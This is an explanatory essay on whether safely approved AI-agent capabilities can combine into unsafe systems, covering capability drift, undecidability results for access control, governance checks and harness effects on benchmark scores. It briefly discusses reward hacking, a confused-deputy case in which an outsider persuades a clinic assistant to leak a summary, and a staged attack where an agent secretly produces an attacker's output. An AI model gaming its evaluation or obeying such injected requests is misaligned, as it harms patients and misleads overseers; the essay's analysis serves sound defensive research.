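A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set of capabilities that becomes safe if any one of them is removed. In the example above, *u*₁ and *u*₂ form one, and the forbidden capability alone trivially forms another. Every unsafe system contains at least one minimal unsafe set, because one can keep removing capabilities until removing any other would make the rest safe. A group of agents is therefore unsafe exactly when its members jointly hold every capability in some minimal unsafe set.

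It follows that separate approval is enough if every minimal unsafe set has a single member, because no combination of safe parts can then contain one. If any minimal unsafe set has two or more members, someone could divide it into two safe parts, and assessors who saw the parts separately would pass both. *Safety as Computation* (2026), a related preprint on reusing answers in automated customer dialogue, counts these divisions. If a rule with *k* preconditions leads to something forbidden, and no smaller group of those preconditions is already unsafe, the preconditions can be divided into two safe parts in 2^(*k*−1) − 1 ways. There are three such divisions for three preconditions and 511 for ten, so a harm with many preconditions can pass separate reviews in many ways.

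Checking whether a given set of capabilities is a minimal unsafe set is easy. One computes the set's closure to confirm that it is unsafe, then removes each member in turn and confirms that the remainder is safe. For a set of fifty capabilities, this takes 51 closure computations, each of them quick. *Safety is Non-Compositional* is therefore mistaken in claiming that the task is coNP-complete, a label for problems that probably have no fast general method. Its hardness proof compares the task with checking a minimal transversal, a set that includes at least one member of every group in a collection and would miss a group if any member were removed, but checking a proposed transversal is easy too. Spera repeats the hardness claim in the Datalog follow-up. This correction, like the counterexamples further on, comes from a new check against the preprint's definitions, not a published finding.

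The number of minimal unsafe sets can become very large. If an attack has twenty stages and either of two tools can carry out each stage, there are more than a million ways to choose one tool for every stage, and each choice is a minimal unsafe set. An assessor doesn't need a list of these sets to check a real system, because one closure computation on the system's current components will show whether they are unsafe together. A complete list would help only someone who had to screen a great many possible combinations very quickly.

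### A leak that takes six months to assemble

Suppose a clinic lets its assistant read patient records in January. In March, the clinic adds a tool that condenses long documents, and in June, one that sends text messages to outside numbers, for appointment reminders. The clinic's policy forbids patient information from leaving the building, and its analyst has written two rules about what the assistant's capabilities allow in combination. If the assistant can read records and condense documents, it can produce short patient summaries. If it can produce those summaries and send text messages, it can leak patient information. The analyst assumes that a full record is too long to send by text.

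| Month | What the clinic approves | What the closure gains | Is the whole safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Reading patient records | Reading records | Yes |
| March | Condensing documents | Condensing; patient summaries | Yes |
| June | Texting outside numbers | Texting; patient information sent outside | No |

Each of the three capabilities is safe alone, and so is each pair, but all three together are unsafe, which makes them a minimal unsafe set. The June approval completes the set by adding the appointment-reminder tool, which looks the least risky of the three.

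The result depends on the rules as much as on the tools. If a colleague points out that the assistant could send a full record in fifty separate messages, the analyst has to add a rule that reading and texting are enough for a leak. The minimal unsafe set then shrinks to two members and no longer includes the document tool. If nobody has thought of a leak, no rule covers it, so it won't appear in any closure. The theorem takes the rules as given, and writing them is probably most of the work.

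The clinic example shows how Campbell's two-stage test works. The first stage checks whether the components have changed by comparing what is running with what the organisation has approved. In June it finds no difference, because the clinic approved all three additions. (Campbell's approved baseline changes with every approval, whereas an assessment baseline stays the same until somebody reassesses the system.) The second stage computes the closure of everything approved so far and compares it with what policy allows. In June the closure contains a leak, so the test raises an alarm.

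Under Campbell's formal definition of compositional drift, each approval only has to be within policy for what was declared. The June reviewer checked a request to send reminders against the rules on reminders and approved it, without working out what reminders would add to a system that already held patient summaries. Reviews of single changes normally don't include that step, which is why Campbell wants a separate check.

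The clinic's March approval added patient summaries to the closure, though neither approval mentioned them. In places Campbell describes the second stage as a search for anything outside the sum of what was approved, which would flag the summaries. But his formal definition compares the closure with the policy, which permits summaries inside the clinic. Capability drift, as defined earlier, is broader, so March already counts as harmless drift if the January assessment did not consider summaries.

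The definition can also mistake a policy change for compositional drift, because it compares each approval with the policy on the day of that approval but compares the total with today's policy. Suppose another clinic has only a texting tool and bans text messages in August. Its case then meets the definition, although no tools have been combined. Campbell presents a second formulation as equivalent, but it avoids this problem by requiring that every approval also fit today's policy.

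The second stage accounts for controls. If the texting tool can send only a fixed reminder template, the leak is still in the closure, but the assistant can't carry it out, so Campbell's alarm doesn't go off. This approach therefore accounts for the firewall, which Spera's model leaves out.

Campbell works through two sequences of three approved changes each. The first consists of the data store, second source and child agent described earlier. The test raises an alarm at the third approval, before the agent has built anything, whereas a comparison of components would detect the forbidden store only once it existed. The second sequence shows that the test does not flag every change. It gives the same agent another summarising tool, a looser rate limit on its reports and a formatting tool. The list of components grows just as much, but the sequence passes because the agent's reach stays within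 policy.

It is less clear that the history of approvals helps catch more problems. Campbell contrasts his approach with existing tools that scan a set of permissions at one moment, but a scan that used the same rules and policy and ran after every approval would also find the clinic's leak in June. The history would show which approval completed the leak and who signed it, which is useful for repair and accountability. Campbell expects his method to find violations that scanners miss, and he has designed but not run a study to test this. The study would use a simulator, with a mix of planted violations and harmless sequences, and count misses, false alarms and delays. The preprint has not yet been peer reviewed. Its guarantee against false alarms holds by definition, provided the policy is right, the components are visible and the closure is correct.

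### Theorems that fail

*Safety is Non-Compositional* also claims that closure has diminishing returns, so that a given capability adds less to a system the more the system already has. The three-capability example refutes this. Adding *u*₂ to a system with no capabilities gives it one new capability, *u*₂ itself. If the system already has *u*₁, adding *u*₂ gives it two, because the rule now produces *f* as well. The preprint cites a textbook theorem about closure systems to support its claim, but no theorem can change the count in this example.

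The error matters for drift because a tool's contribution can grow after it is installed. A tool that adds almost nothing in January can complete a dangerous combination in June. If the theorem had been true, an operator could have measured each tool's contribution at installation and known that it would never grow. The same rule that makes separate safety checks unreliable also makes diminishing returns fail.

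The preprint's guarantee for choosing which capabilities to acquire, which it derives from diminishing returns, is also false. Under this guarantee, a greedy method, which always takes whatever adds the most at that moment, would achieve at least 63 per cent (1 − 1/*e*) of the best possible result. Suppose a system starts with nothing and may acquire two capabilities from among *x*, *y*, *p* and *q*. Capabilities *p* and *q* each unlock one further capability. Alone, *x* and *y* unlock nothing, but together they unlock 98. The greedy method takes *p* for a gain of two, then *q* for another two, and ends with four. Taking *x* and *y* would have given 100. Replacing 98 with larger numbers can make the greedy result an arbitrarily small share of the best one, so no fixed percentage can be guaranteed. *Safety as Computation* cites the diminishing-returns theorem without correcting it.

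A third failure concerns the safe audit surface, which the preprint presents as its main practical product. It is a report of three lists covering what a system can do now and what it could safely gain. The first contains capabilities the system has only because of joint rules. The second contains near misses, which are capabilities that the system could safely add and that are the only missing precondition of some rule. The third ranks possible additions by how much each would unlock and is cut off at a length the auditor chooses. The preprint claims that the report is complete, meaning that anything the system could safely acquire is in one of the lists or follows from something that is.

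The proof depends on a claim, called the First-Step Lemma in the preprint's newest version, that a safe route to a new capability can begin with a near miss. Suppose a system has no capabilities, and a rule produces a harmless capability *g* from *u*₁ and *u*₂. The system can safely acquire *u*₁, then *u*₂, and so reach *g*. But the rule lacks two preconditions rather than one, so neither *u*₁ nor *u*₂ is a near miss and the list of near misses is empty. The claim also fails for a capability that appears in no rule, because the system could acquire it directly even though it is not a missing precondition of any rule. The ranked list might happen to include these capabilities, but it might also cut them off.

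So the proof of completeness fails. An auditor can still trust what the first two lists contain, but a capability's absence from the report does not show that it is out of reach. This gap matters when assessing drift because several components may be added within a few weeks, and a rule that lacks two preconditions today may lack none next month.

The revised preprint corrects none of these errors, but it now lists as open problems some questions that an earlier version claimed to have answered, such as how many logged runs are needed to learn a system's rules. The non-compositionality proof and the simple check of computing the closure after each addition and comparing it with the forbidden list do not depend on the faulty theorems.

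### How often tasks have joint preconditions

The proof shows that safe parts can combine badly, but not how often they do. *Safety is Non-Compositional* has data on a related question, how often a task includes a step with joint preconditions. It examines 900 trajectories (records of the tool calls that complete a task) from two public 2023 benchmarks, ToolBench and TaskBench. At least one step had joint preconditions in 42.6 per cent of them (95 per cent confidence interval 39.4 to 45.8). The share was higher in ToolBench (47.4 per cent) than in TaskBench (36.5 per cent).

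The study also compares ways of planning the tool calls, counting an error whenever a planner starts a step before all its preconditions are met, such as booking a flight without checking the visa. On ToolBench records in which the tools responded at different times, a planner that followed a fixed sequence made this error in 38.2 per cent of the cases with joint preconditions, and one that used single-precondition arrows made it in 21.4 per cent. The closure-based planner never made it, but the preprint acknowledges that this follows from a theorem and that the experiment only confirms that the software works.

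The preprint acknowledges weaknesses in its main figure. An automated rule identified the joint preconditions in ToolBench. Human annotators checked a tenth of the sample and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), but annotators can agree and still make the same mistakes. The same team processed both benchmarks. It plans to repeat the analysis on AgentBench and Gorilla, which have independent labels, but those results are pending. The records are also about three years old, and agents now do longer tasks with more tools.

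A better sample would not solve the main problem, which is that a joint precondition is not in itself a danger. Most of the dependencies in the data are presumably as harmless as needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight, and the study did not test whether any of the combinations led to something forbidden. The preprint says that its results show how common joint dependencies are, not that any safety incident occurred. The figure shows that one condition in the theorem is common, which few people would have doubted, but it does not estimate how often safe components make an unsafe system.

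In the follow-up, Spera reads more into the numbers, describing each planning error as a case of two safe sets whose combination is forbidden, although the original study counted steps taken too early. Spera also attributes the 42.6 per cent to a telecoms deployment with twelve capabilities, while the original study attributes it to the two benchmarks. Only one of these attributions can be right, and the original study gives far more detail.

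Spera works for Minerva CQ, and according to a footnote in the first preprint, a provisional patent has been filed on methods that use hypergraph closure to verify the safety of modular AI systems. Spera therefore has a commercial interest in such methods being needed. That is a reason to wait for independent data on how often the problem arises, but not to doubt the three-capability proof, which readers can quickly check for themselves.

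### What security researchers already knew

An obvious objection is that none of this is new. Auditors have long refused to let one employee both create a supplier record and approve payments to that supplier, because the employee could pay a supplier that doesn't exist. Access-control specialists call such pairs toxic permission combinations and use software to find them. Campbell describes two more precedents. The first is tools such as BloodHound, which map the accounts, permissions and machines in a network and look for routes an intruder could take from a minor account to an important one, even when no single permission on the route looks alarming. The second is the confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. For example, an outsider might text the clinic's assistant and persuade it to send another patient's summary, which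 the outsider has no permission to see.

Campbell accepts the objection and claims credit only for applying the basic observation to agents whose components change over time, through approvals that each looked correct. Toxic-combination software usually works from a catalogue of known bad pairs, so it will miss a pair that nobody has listed. Computing the full reach and comparing it with a policy could find such a pair, provided someone has written the rules that lead to it.

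*Safety is Non-Compositional* goes further and claims the first formal proof that safe capabilities can combine into an unsafe whole. It contrasts its approach with assume-guarantee reasoning, a long-established method in software engineering in which engineers verify a component under stated assumptions about its surroundings. The preprint first argues that engineers use this method to check a fixed assembly against a chosen property, while closure covers everything that a growing collection could ever reach. The distinction has some merit, since growth is what makes an assessment go out of date. But the closure model also fixes its list of capabilities in advance, and an agent that writes its own tools may gain capabilities outside that list. This raises the harder question of whether anyone can bound such an agent's growth at all.

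The second argument, that assume-guarantee reasoning could not prevent the failure because both components behave correctly, seems wrong. An engineer could certify the file reader as safe on the assumption that nothing else in the system can post to the web. Adding the web tool would break that assumption, and checking the assumptions would reveal this. The preprint also points out that its complexity results match those of the older field, but it relies for this on the mistaken result about minimal unsafe sets. In the follow-up, Spera concedes that the link between joint rules and formal logic is classical and says the novelty is in making the equivalence exact.

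The theorem is best read as a short statement of something security specialists already acted on. It is useful because it shows that assessors can't address drift and make a composed system safe just by inspecting each component more carefully. In the three-capability example, inspecting either component for longer would reveal nothing more, because the missing information is the rule that connects them.

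## Whether growth can be bounded in advance

A closure covers the components a system has today. An operator who expects to keep adding tools would also like to know whether any later version of the system could reach something forbidden.

### Two meanings of "unbounded"

Suppose a company lets its staff connect any of 200 tools to the office assistant, and its analyst has written every composition rule that applies to them. Staff could choose from about 10⁶⁰ selections, but the analyst can cover them all by computing the closure of the whole catalogue. Adding capabilities never shrinks a closure, so this one contains the closure of every selection. If it contains nothing forbidden, staff can connect whatever they like. It probably will contain something forbidden, since a file reader and a web form are enough for a leak. The company then has to ban certain combinations or recompute the closure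 at each addition.

The bound no longer holds once a 201st tool is added, because that tool can bring rules that connect it to the other 200. The analyst can then calculate a new finite bound, but cannot set a limit today on what the catalogue will contain in ten years. "Unbounded" here means only that the list can keep getting longer.

A stronger sense concerns whether we can predict where the growth leads, which may be impossible even if the ways a system can grow are fixed and completely known. Computer scientists proved this in the 1970s for permissions in operating systems. Their results also show that the two senses are distinct, because analysis can be easy for a system that can grow forever and very hard for one that can't grow at all.

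### Why no algorithm can predict every leak

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, model a computer system as a table. Each row stands for a subject (a user or a running program), each column for an object such as a file, and each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Subjects count as objects too, so a subject can hold rights over itself. A fixed list of commands changes the table. A command checks that certain rights are present, then enters or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, one command might let the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it. A right leaks when a command puts it into a cell that did not contain it. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, from a given starting table, can leak a given right.

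No algorithm can answer this question for every system. The proof shows that such a table can imitate a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that moves along an endless tape, reads and writes one symbol at a time, and switches between a finite number of internal states. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach a given final state. The imitation works as follows:

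1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that its subject holds over itself. The machine's current state becomes another such right, held by the subject at the machine's position on the tape.
3. Each instruction of the machine becomes a command that checks for the old state and symbol, deletes them, enters the new symbol, and gives the new state to a neighbouring subject.
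4. When the machine moves past the last cell it has used, the command also creates a new subject.

At most one command applies at any moment, so the table simulates the Turing machine step by step. The right that stands for the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could decide every safety question could therefore also decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

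Writing a separate algorithm for each system doesn't always help. Harrison and colleagues also constructed a single list of commands that simulates a universal machine, which can run any other machine's program. For that list, no algorithm gives the right answer for every starting table.

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the original paper, but neither affects the undecidability proof. They also question the 1976 paper's definition of a leak, which counts a right as leaked if someone removes it and later restores it. They prefer asking whether a right can appear where it was absent at the start, which is closer to comparing a system with its baseline. They show that this question is also undecidable.

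### Systems whose growth is predictable

Harrison and colleagues give an algorithm for answering the safety question in systems where each command performs only one operation, though they call such systems "not terribly realistic". For example, one command can't both create a file and record its owner.

If no command can create anything, the table has finitely many possible states, so a program could in principle search them all. But the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a modest amount of memory, and solving it probably takes exponential time. It is harder than computing a closure because these commands can delete rights, so their order matters.

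Forbidding deletion does not make the question decidable if systems can still create objects. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* reports that Harrison and Ruzzo later showed the question stays undecidable even if no command checks more than two rights, but becomes decidable if no command checks more than one. Joint preconditions, which already make separate approval unreliable, therefore also rule out a general method for predicting growth once a system can create new objects.

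| System | Can it create new objects? | Can an algorithm predict leaks? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed catalogue with known composition rules | No | Yes, quickly |
| General commands, but none that create | No | Yes, but probably very slowly |
| One operation per command | Yes | Yes |
| No deletion, one check per command | Yes | Yes |
| No deletion, two checks per command | Yes | No |
| Take-grant rules | Yes | Yes, quickly |
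| General commands | Yes | No |

The take-grant model is the most encouraging case. It represents a system as a graph whose arrows are labeled with rights, with only four rules for changing it. A subject with a *take* right over another node can take any right that node holds. A subject with a *grant* right over a node can give that node any right the subject holds. Subjects can also create new nodes and give up rights.

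Suppose the office assistant can take rights from the payments agent, and the assistant has a right to read contracts that the payments agent lacks. The payments agent creates a shared container and holds take and grant rights over it. The assistant takes the grant right from the payments agent and uses it to put the right to read contracts in the container. The payments agent then takes that right from the container. Rights can therefore pass in either direction along a take or grant arrow if both agents cooperate.

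Subjects can create new nodes forever, but the new nodes only help to pass existing rights around, so a program only has to look for a suitable path in the starting graph. *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* (Jones, Lipton and Snyder, 1976) showed that this search takes time proportional to the size of the graph. An operator can apply the same idea by treating any group of agents that freely share permissions as one agent with all the group's permissions.

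### What carries over to AI agents

Agents can create files, skills, accounts and sub-agents, and can pass logins to one another. A platform that allows all this under general enough rules could fall into the undecidable class. The proof doesn't show that any particular platform does, because the system it describes was designed only to imitate a Turing machine. The proof also covers every possible sequence of commands, including those no agent would choose, so it doesn't show what is likely to happen.

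Harrison and colleagues recommend removing trusted subjects from the table before asking the question, since an owner can always give a file away. The same advice applies to drift. An administrator can connect the office assistant to anything, so a useful analysis leaves out the administrator and covers only what the assistant and its users can add by themselves.

The formal model covers access but not competence. Its table would show that an AI model has the right to run a debugger, but not whether the AI model can find a security hole with it. The formal model also assumes a fixed set of commands, whereas a new tool can add more. Even if the safety question were decidable, nobody could analyse a service that another company will launch next year.

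Code execution makes it difficult even to list an agent's components. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate tool use, discusses two systems that make their own tools. CRAFT builds and verifies a specialised toolset before retrieving tools for a task, while CREATOR separates making a tool from deciding to use it, running it and repairing it. A catalogue written beforehand would not include the tools they make. Zhou calls code execution "formally declared yet semantically unbounded", since an inventory can show that an agent runs code without showing what the code will do. The general obstacle is Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide, for every program, any non-trivial question about what the program computes.

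However, a program can affect only what its environment lets it reach. On a machine with no network connection and no logins, it can calculate anything but can't send a contract to a competitor. If an agent can execute code, an assessor can therefore include everything the environment allows in the closure. This will overstate what the agent is likely to do, but it is an upper bound on what the agent can access as long as the isolation holds. An assessor can learn little from it about the agent's competence, because the agent might write itself a better scaffold.

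### The Agent Governance Trilemma

Zhou's wider conclusion, the Agent Governance Trilemma, is that no agent with a fixed computing budget can maximise capability, performance and security together. Performance means the share of the budget that goes to useful work. Zhou argues that fully verifying the behaviour of an agent that can run any program takes at least as much computing as the original work, so performance is at most one half. If most of the budget goes to useful work instead, the agent is less secure. Agents with only bounded tools avoid this trade-off, because a verifier can look up each result in a table prepared in advance.

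The preprint's introduction says the paper proves the trilemma, but the later section calls the trilemma an informal observation, gives proof sketches and leaves a formal version to future work.

The claim about computation depends on defining verification narrowly, as checking that an output matches what the declared model would have produced from the same input. Running the model again is an obvious way to do that, and it roughly doubles the computation. But this doesn't establish a minimum amount of computation for every task. Checking that two numbers multiply to give a third takes one multiplication, while finding them can take far longer. The proof sketch also relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the length of the shortest program that produces an output, not how long the program runs.

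This kind of verification wouldn't detect most drift anyway. If the office assistant posts a contract to a website, rerunning the same model on the same input may just reproduce the leak. The checks that do detect a new tool are fast. Zhou's software compares a cryptographic fingerprint of the agent's tools with the one in its certificate, and in a test with five agents, all the governance checks together added about 10 milliseconds to a run of about 60 seconds. They caught six of seven staged attacks, including an unapproved tool. Detecting the seventh, in which an agent secretly produced an attacker's output, required replaying the model after the run. Zhou designed the attacks, so the test shows that the checks work as intended but doesn't show how they would perform against an outsider.

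A verifier can also replay only a sample of runs. Replaying one in ten would leave about 91 per cent of the budget for useful work. By Zhou's formula, an agent that passes 100 randomly chosen checks probably deviates in less than about 3 per cent of cases, at 95 per cent confidence. That may be good enough for summaries, but even one deviation in a thousand could be serious when the agent is making payments.

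The other parts of the trilemma are also weak. Rice's theorem rules out a perfect analysis of arbitrary programs regardless of the verifier's resources, so it can't show that security falls as the verification budget shrinks. The lookup table for bounded tools is possible only in theory. A search tool that accepts 100 letters and spaces has about 10¹⁴³ possible inputs, and the correct results change whenever the web does.

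The largest burden may be human review. Zhou's scheme requires a person or organisation to approve an agent's tools again whenever they change, and the preprint estimates about 520 certificate operations a year for ten tools with weekly updates. Each operation takes a computer less than a ten-thousandth of a second, but a person who spent ten minutes reviewing each one would need about 87 hours a year. Zhou suggests approving whole ranges of tool versions to reduce the number of renewals, but this would let some changes through without review.

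### Whether evaluation can keep up with new tools

In the theoretical preprint *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) argue that as an agent gains more tools, the share of its behaviour that evaluators cover falls towards zero. They study reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its evaluation without doing what its developer wanted.

They assume that each tool adds at least one thing to evaluate, such as whether the agent uses it correctly, and that a fixed fraction α of all pairs of tools adds at least one more, such as whether the agent correctly passes the first tool's output to the second. An agent with *T* tools then has at least *T* + α*T*(*T* − 1)/2 things to evaluate, which grows roughly with the square of *T*. If evaluating each one takes at least a fixed amount of the evaluation budget, and that budget grows more slowly than *T*²,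 the share that can be evaluated tends to zero as *T* grows.

That much follows from the assumptions. How soon it matters depends on the numbers. Suppose that one pair in ten interacts, that each such pair adds exactly one thing to evaluate, and that the budget pays for five checks per tool:

| Tools | Things to evaluate | Checks the budget allows | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 15 | 50 | All |
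| 100 | 595 | 500 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 50,950 | 5,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | About 5 million | 50,000 | 1% |

The most doubtful assumption is that α stays fixed. If each tool interacts with at most ten others, however many the company adds, the number of things to evaluate grows only in proportion to the number of tools, and an ordinary budget can keep up. Wang and Huang exclude the case in which no tools interact, because combining tools would then be pointless, but they don't consider an α that shrinks as tools are added. Operators can make it shrink by keeping groups of tools apart. However, the formula counts only pairs. The clinic's leak needed three capabilities, and the number of possible triples grows even faster than the number of pairs.

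The assumption that each check takes a fixed amount of effort is also questionable, because a single filter on outgoing documents covers every combination of a file reader and an outside channel. Wang and Huang consider a related objection, that one evaluator could judge an agent's whole run. They reply that a single score gives the agent feedback on only one dimension. That is reasonable if the aim is to improve every aspect of the agent's work, but an assessor who wants to know whether a confidential document left the company needs only a yes or no, however many tools were involved.

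The paper's further claim, that reward hacking gets worse without limit as coverage falls, doesn't follow. Its proof relies on distortion always rising with the uncovered share, but the earlier result it cites doesn't establish this. Suppose a task has ten equally important aspects, the evaluation covers five of them, and the agent responds equally to the evaluation and to its developer's real aims. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent puts 80 per cent of its effort into the covered aspects, where 50 per cent would be best. With 1,000 aspects and still five covered, it puts in 2 per cent, where 0.5 per cent would be best. The misplaced effort falls from 30 per cent of the total to 1.5 per cent, because the evaluation now neglects nearly all the aspects equally. This counterexample is a new calculation from the paper's definitions, not a published finding.

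Wang and Huang have not tested their theory. They propose giving the same model larger and larger sets of tools and measuring the aspects of quality that its evaluation does not cover.

A reported coverage figure can also hide untested combinations of tools. *AgentAssay* (2026), a preprint on testing agents, defines tool coverage as the share of available tools that the tests call at least once. If one test makes the office assistant open a file and another makes it fetch a web page, its tool coverage is 100 per cent, even though no test uses both. *AgentAssay* acknowledges that the measure ignores how a tool is used, and adds four other measures, including one for the paths an agent takes.

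### Limits that hold for unknown components

An operator can limit some consequences of growth without predicting it. A daily cap of £100 on an account limits what the assistant can spend from it, however many skills the assistant writes. Every system already has limits on computing power, permissions and the model's skill, but these don't make exact prediction easy. Harrison and colleagues point out that finite resources make the safety question decidable in real systems, but answering it can still take too long.

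Operators can also check the next change, even though the general problem is undecidable. Harrison and colleagues compare the problem with designing a programming language. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, so designers make their languages pass a test that recognises only some unambiguous grammars. An operator can similarly install only components that pass a conservative test, though this will reject some harmless ones. For components already in use, Surapani and colleagues recommend checking authority at every tool call instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start. But they list limits on the combined effect of many permitted actions, called aggregation, among the main unresolved gaps. For example, the clinic's assistant could send a patient's record in fifty messages, each of which might pass its own check.

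Restricting how a system grows is another way to restore predictability. Bishop describes a class of systems in which nothing can have more rights than its creator and types of subject cannot create one another in a cycle. The safety question is decidable for this class. Zhou's certificates impose similar limits, since a sub-agent can't receive higher authority than its parent and each delegation reduces the remaining delegation depth. But Zhou's framework does not govern the content that agents send each other. One agent could read a contract and pass the text to another that posts it online, without either agent exceeding its permissions or any right being transferred.

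Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996), in *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, a report for the US Air Force, describe the Bell-LaPadula model of computer security, in which every untrusted program has a security level. The program may read only from its own level or below and write only to its own level or above. Nobody has to inspect the program, so the rule would also apply to code that an agent had just written. The weak point is trusted programs, such as file servers, which are exempt because they have to work at several levels.

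Researchers looked for security properties that a whole system keeps if all its parts have them. One candidate, deducibility security, requires that outsiders can't rule out any possible sequence of confidential inputs from what they see. But a system built by connecting programs that have this property can lack it. Suppose program A receives confidential messages from staff, and programs A and B also send each other confidential messages, including a random number of dummies. At the end of the day, each program publishes only whether it handled an odd or even number of messages. Outsiders can't learn anything about the messages a program received from its result alone, because the dummies could account for it. But both totals include the messages between A and B, so if one is odd and the other even, the staff must have sent an odd number.

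A stricter property, restrictiveness, does survive composition. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) reports that connecting restrictive systems produces another restrictive system. The failure of separate approval in Spera's proof therefore does not apply to every safety property. If the first components and all later ones are restrictive, the operator has a guarantee about information leaks that covers components nobody has built yet. The way components are connected also matters. *The composability of non-interference* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1995) proved that a related property survives when there is no feedback between the parts, and gave a method of connecting parts that preserves it when there is.

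These guarantees can be hard to meet, and they don't cover harms such as unauthorised payments. Shi, McDermid and Moffett (1993), in *Applying noninterference to composition of systems*, warn that composable properties may require too much of individual components. Noninterference would be a severe demand on an AI agent, because it requires that confidential inputs make no difference to what outsiders see. An assistant that read a confidential budget before replying to a supplier would fail even if it quoted nothing, because a different budget might have led to a different reply. A company could meet the requirement by running one copy of the model on confidential files and another on the web, with nothing passing from the first to the second, but it would then lose much of the benefit of connecting the two tools.

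## Experiments on what tools and scaffolds add to a fixed model

Proofs about composed systems start from a specified set of capabilities and rules. Experiments can instead keep a model's weights fixed, change the software around it, and measure how the results differ. Most of them measure competence, because test scores are easier to compare than lists of everything a system could reach.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

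ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. Its score depends partly on how many actions a system needs compared with a typical person. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds and published both results on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness.

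The scaffolds differ in what Astra keeps between moves. With the Standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When a conversation grows long, this harness uses compaction, which replaces older material with a summary.

The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. Comparing equal settings gives a gap of 36 points at maximum effort and 45 points at high effort:

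| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Provider Adapter runs cost less at every setting, so extra spending doesn't explain the gap. ARC Prize lists one score per setting and doesn't explain why Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little when it used the Standard harness, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

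OpenAI had found the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when engineers kept its reasoning and turned on compaction. The official scaffold had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI gives no separate score for each change, and it has an interest in attributing a low score to the scaffold rather than the model. But ARC Prize's own runs with Astra suggest the same effect.

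ARC Prize treats only Standard harness scores as comparable between companies, because that harness gives every model the same minimal interface and leaves it to decide what to write down. A score from the Provider Adapter harness also reflects the quality of the provider's memory software. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how easily people confused the two kinds of score. Many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only the lower score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with that harness.

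The Standard harness is suitable for comparing models, but it doesn't represent the systems customers use well. OpenAI says that it retains reasoning and uses compaction in its own products, so an assessor who used only the Standard harness would have underestimated Astra from the start. That would be a failure of elicitation. It would be capability drift if a company had an assistant assessed on a scaffold that discards earlier reasoning and later moved the same model to one that retains it. Both scaffolds allow Astra the same actions in a game, so the experiment shows a large gain in competence and none in access. ARC Prize also points out that the games, unlike most other work, have fixed, closed-ended rules.

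### Smaller differences in software work

Before these tests, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) had collected published results for tools, prompting methods and agent scaffolds in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. For each technique they estimated a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute the plain model would need to match the enhanced one. For example, Toolformer, a small model with a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the estimated gain was more than 20. Most of the techniques had an estimated gain of more than five.

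Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they warn that the researchers who developed the techniques may have chosen benchmarks that favor them. Several of the techniques, including Toolformer, also involve fine-tuning, so the model itself changed. The measure makes no sense when no amount of training would let a model do the task without the tool, which is usually the case when the tool gives the model access to something.

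More recent experiments do keep the weights fixed, and they find much smaller effects in software work. In the October preprint *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three scaffolds that programmers use: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single tool, a command line, while the other two add long instructions and tools for searching and editing files. The tasks, taken from SWE-bench Verified, were to fix real faults in published software.

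The study's main innovation was to rerun the same model in the same scaffold as a baseline for comparison. On the 45 hardest tasks, the median rerun changed the outcome of 13 per cent of tasks. Swapping the scaffold also changed 13 per cent, and swapping the model changed 26 per cent. No scaffold was best for every model. On a larger set of tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models. Removing either the file-editing tools or the command line from Claude Code left Claude Opus 5 within one task of its usual result.

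There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the larger set, probably because it doesn't let a model continue an answer that has hit the length limit. Of the 34 attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set. A scaffold's effect on one model is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on another.

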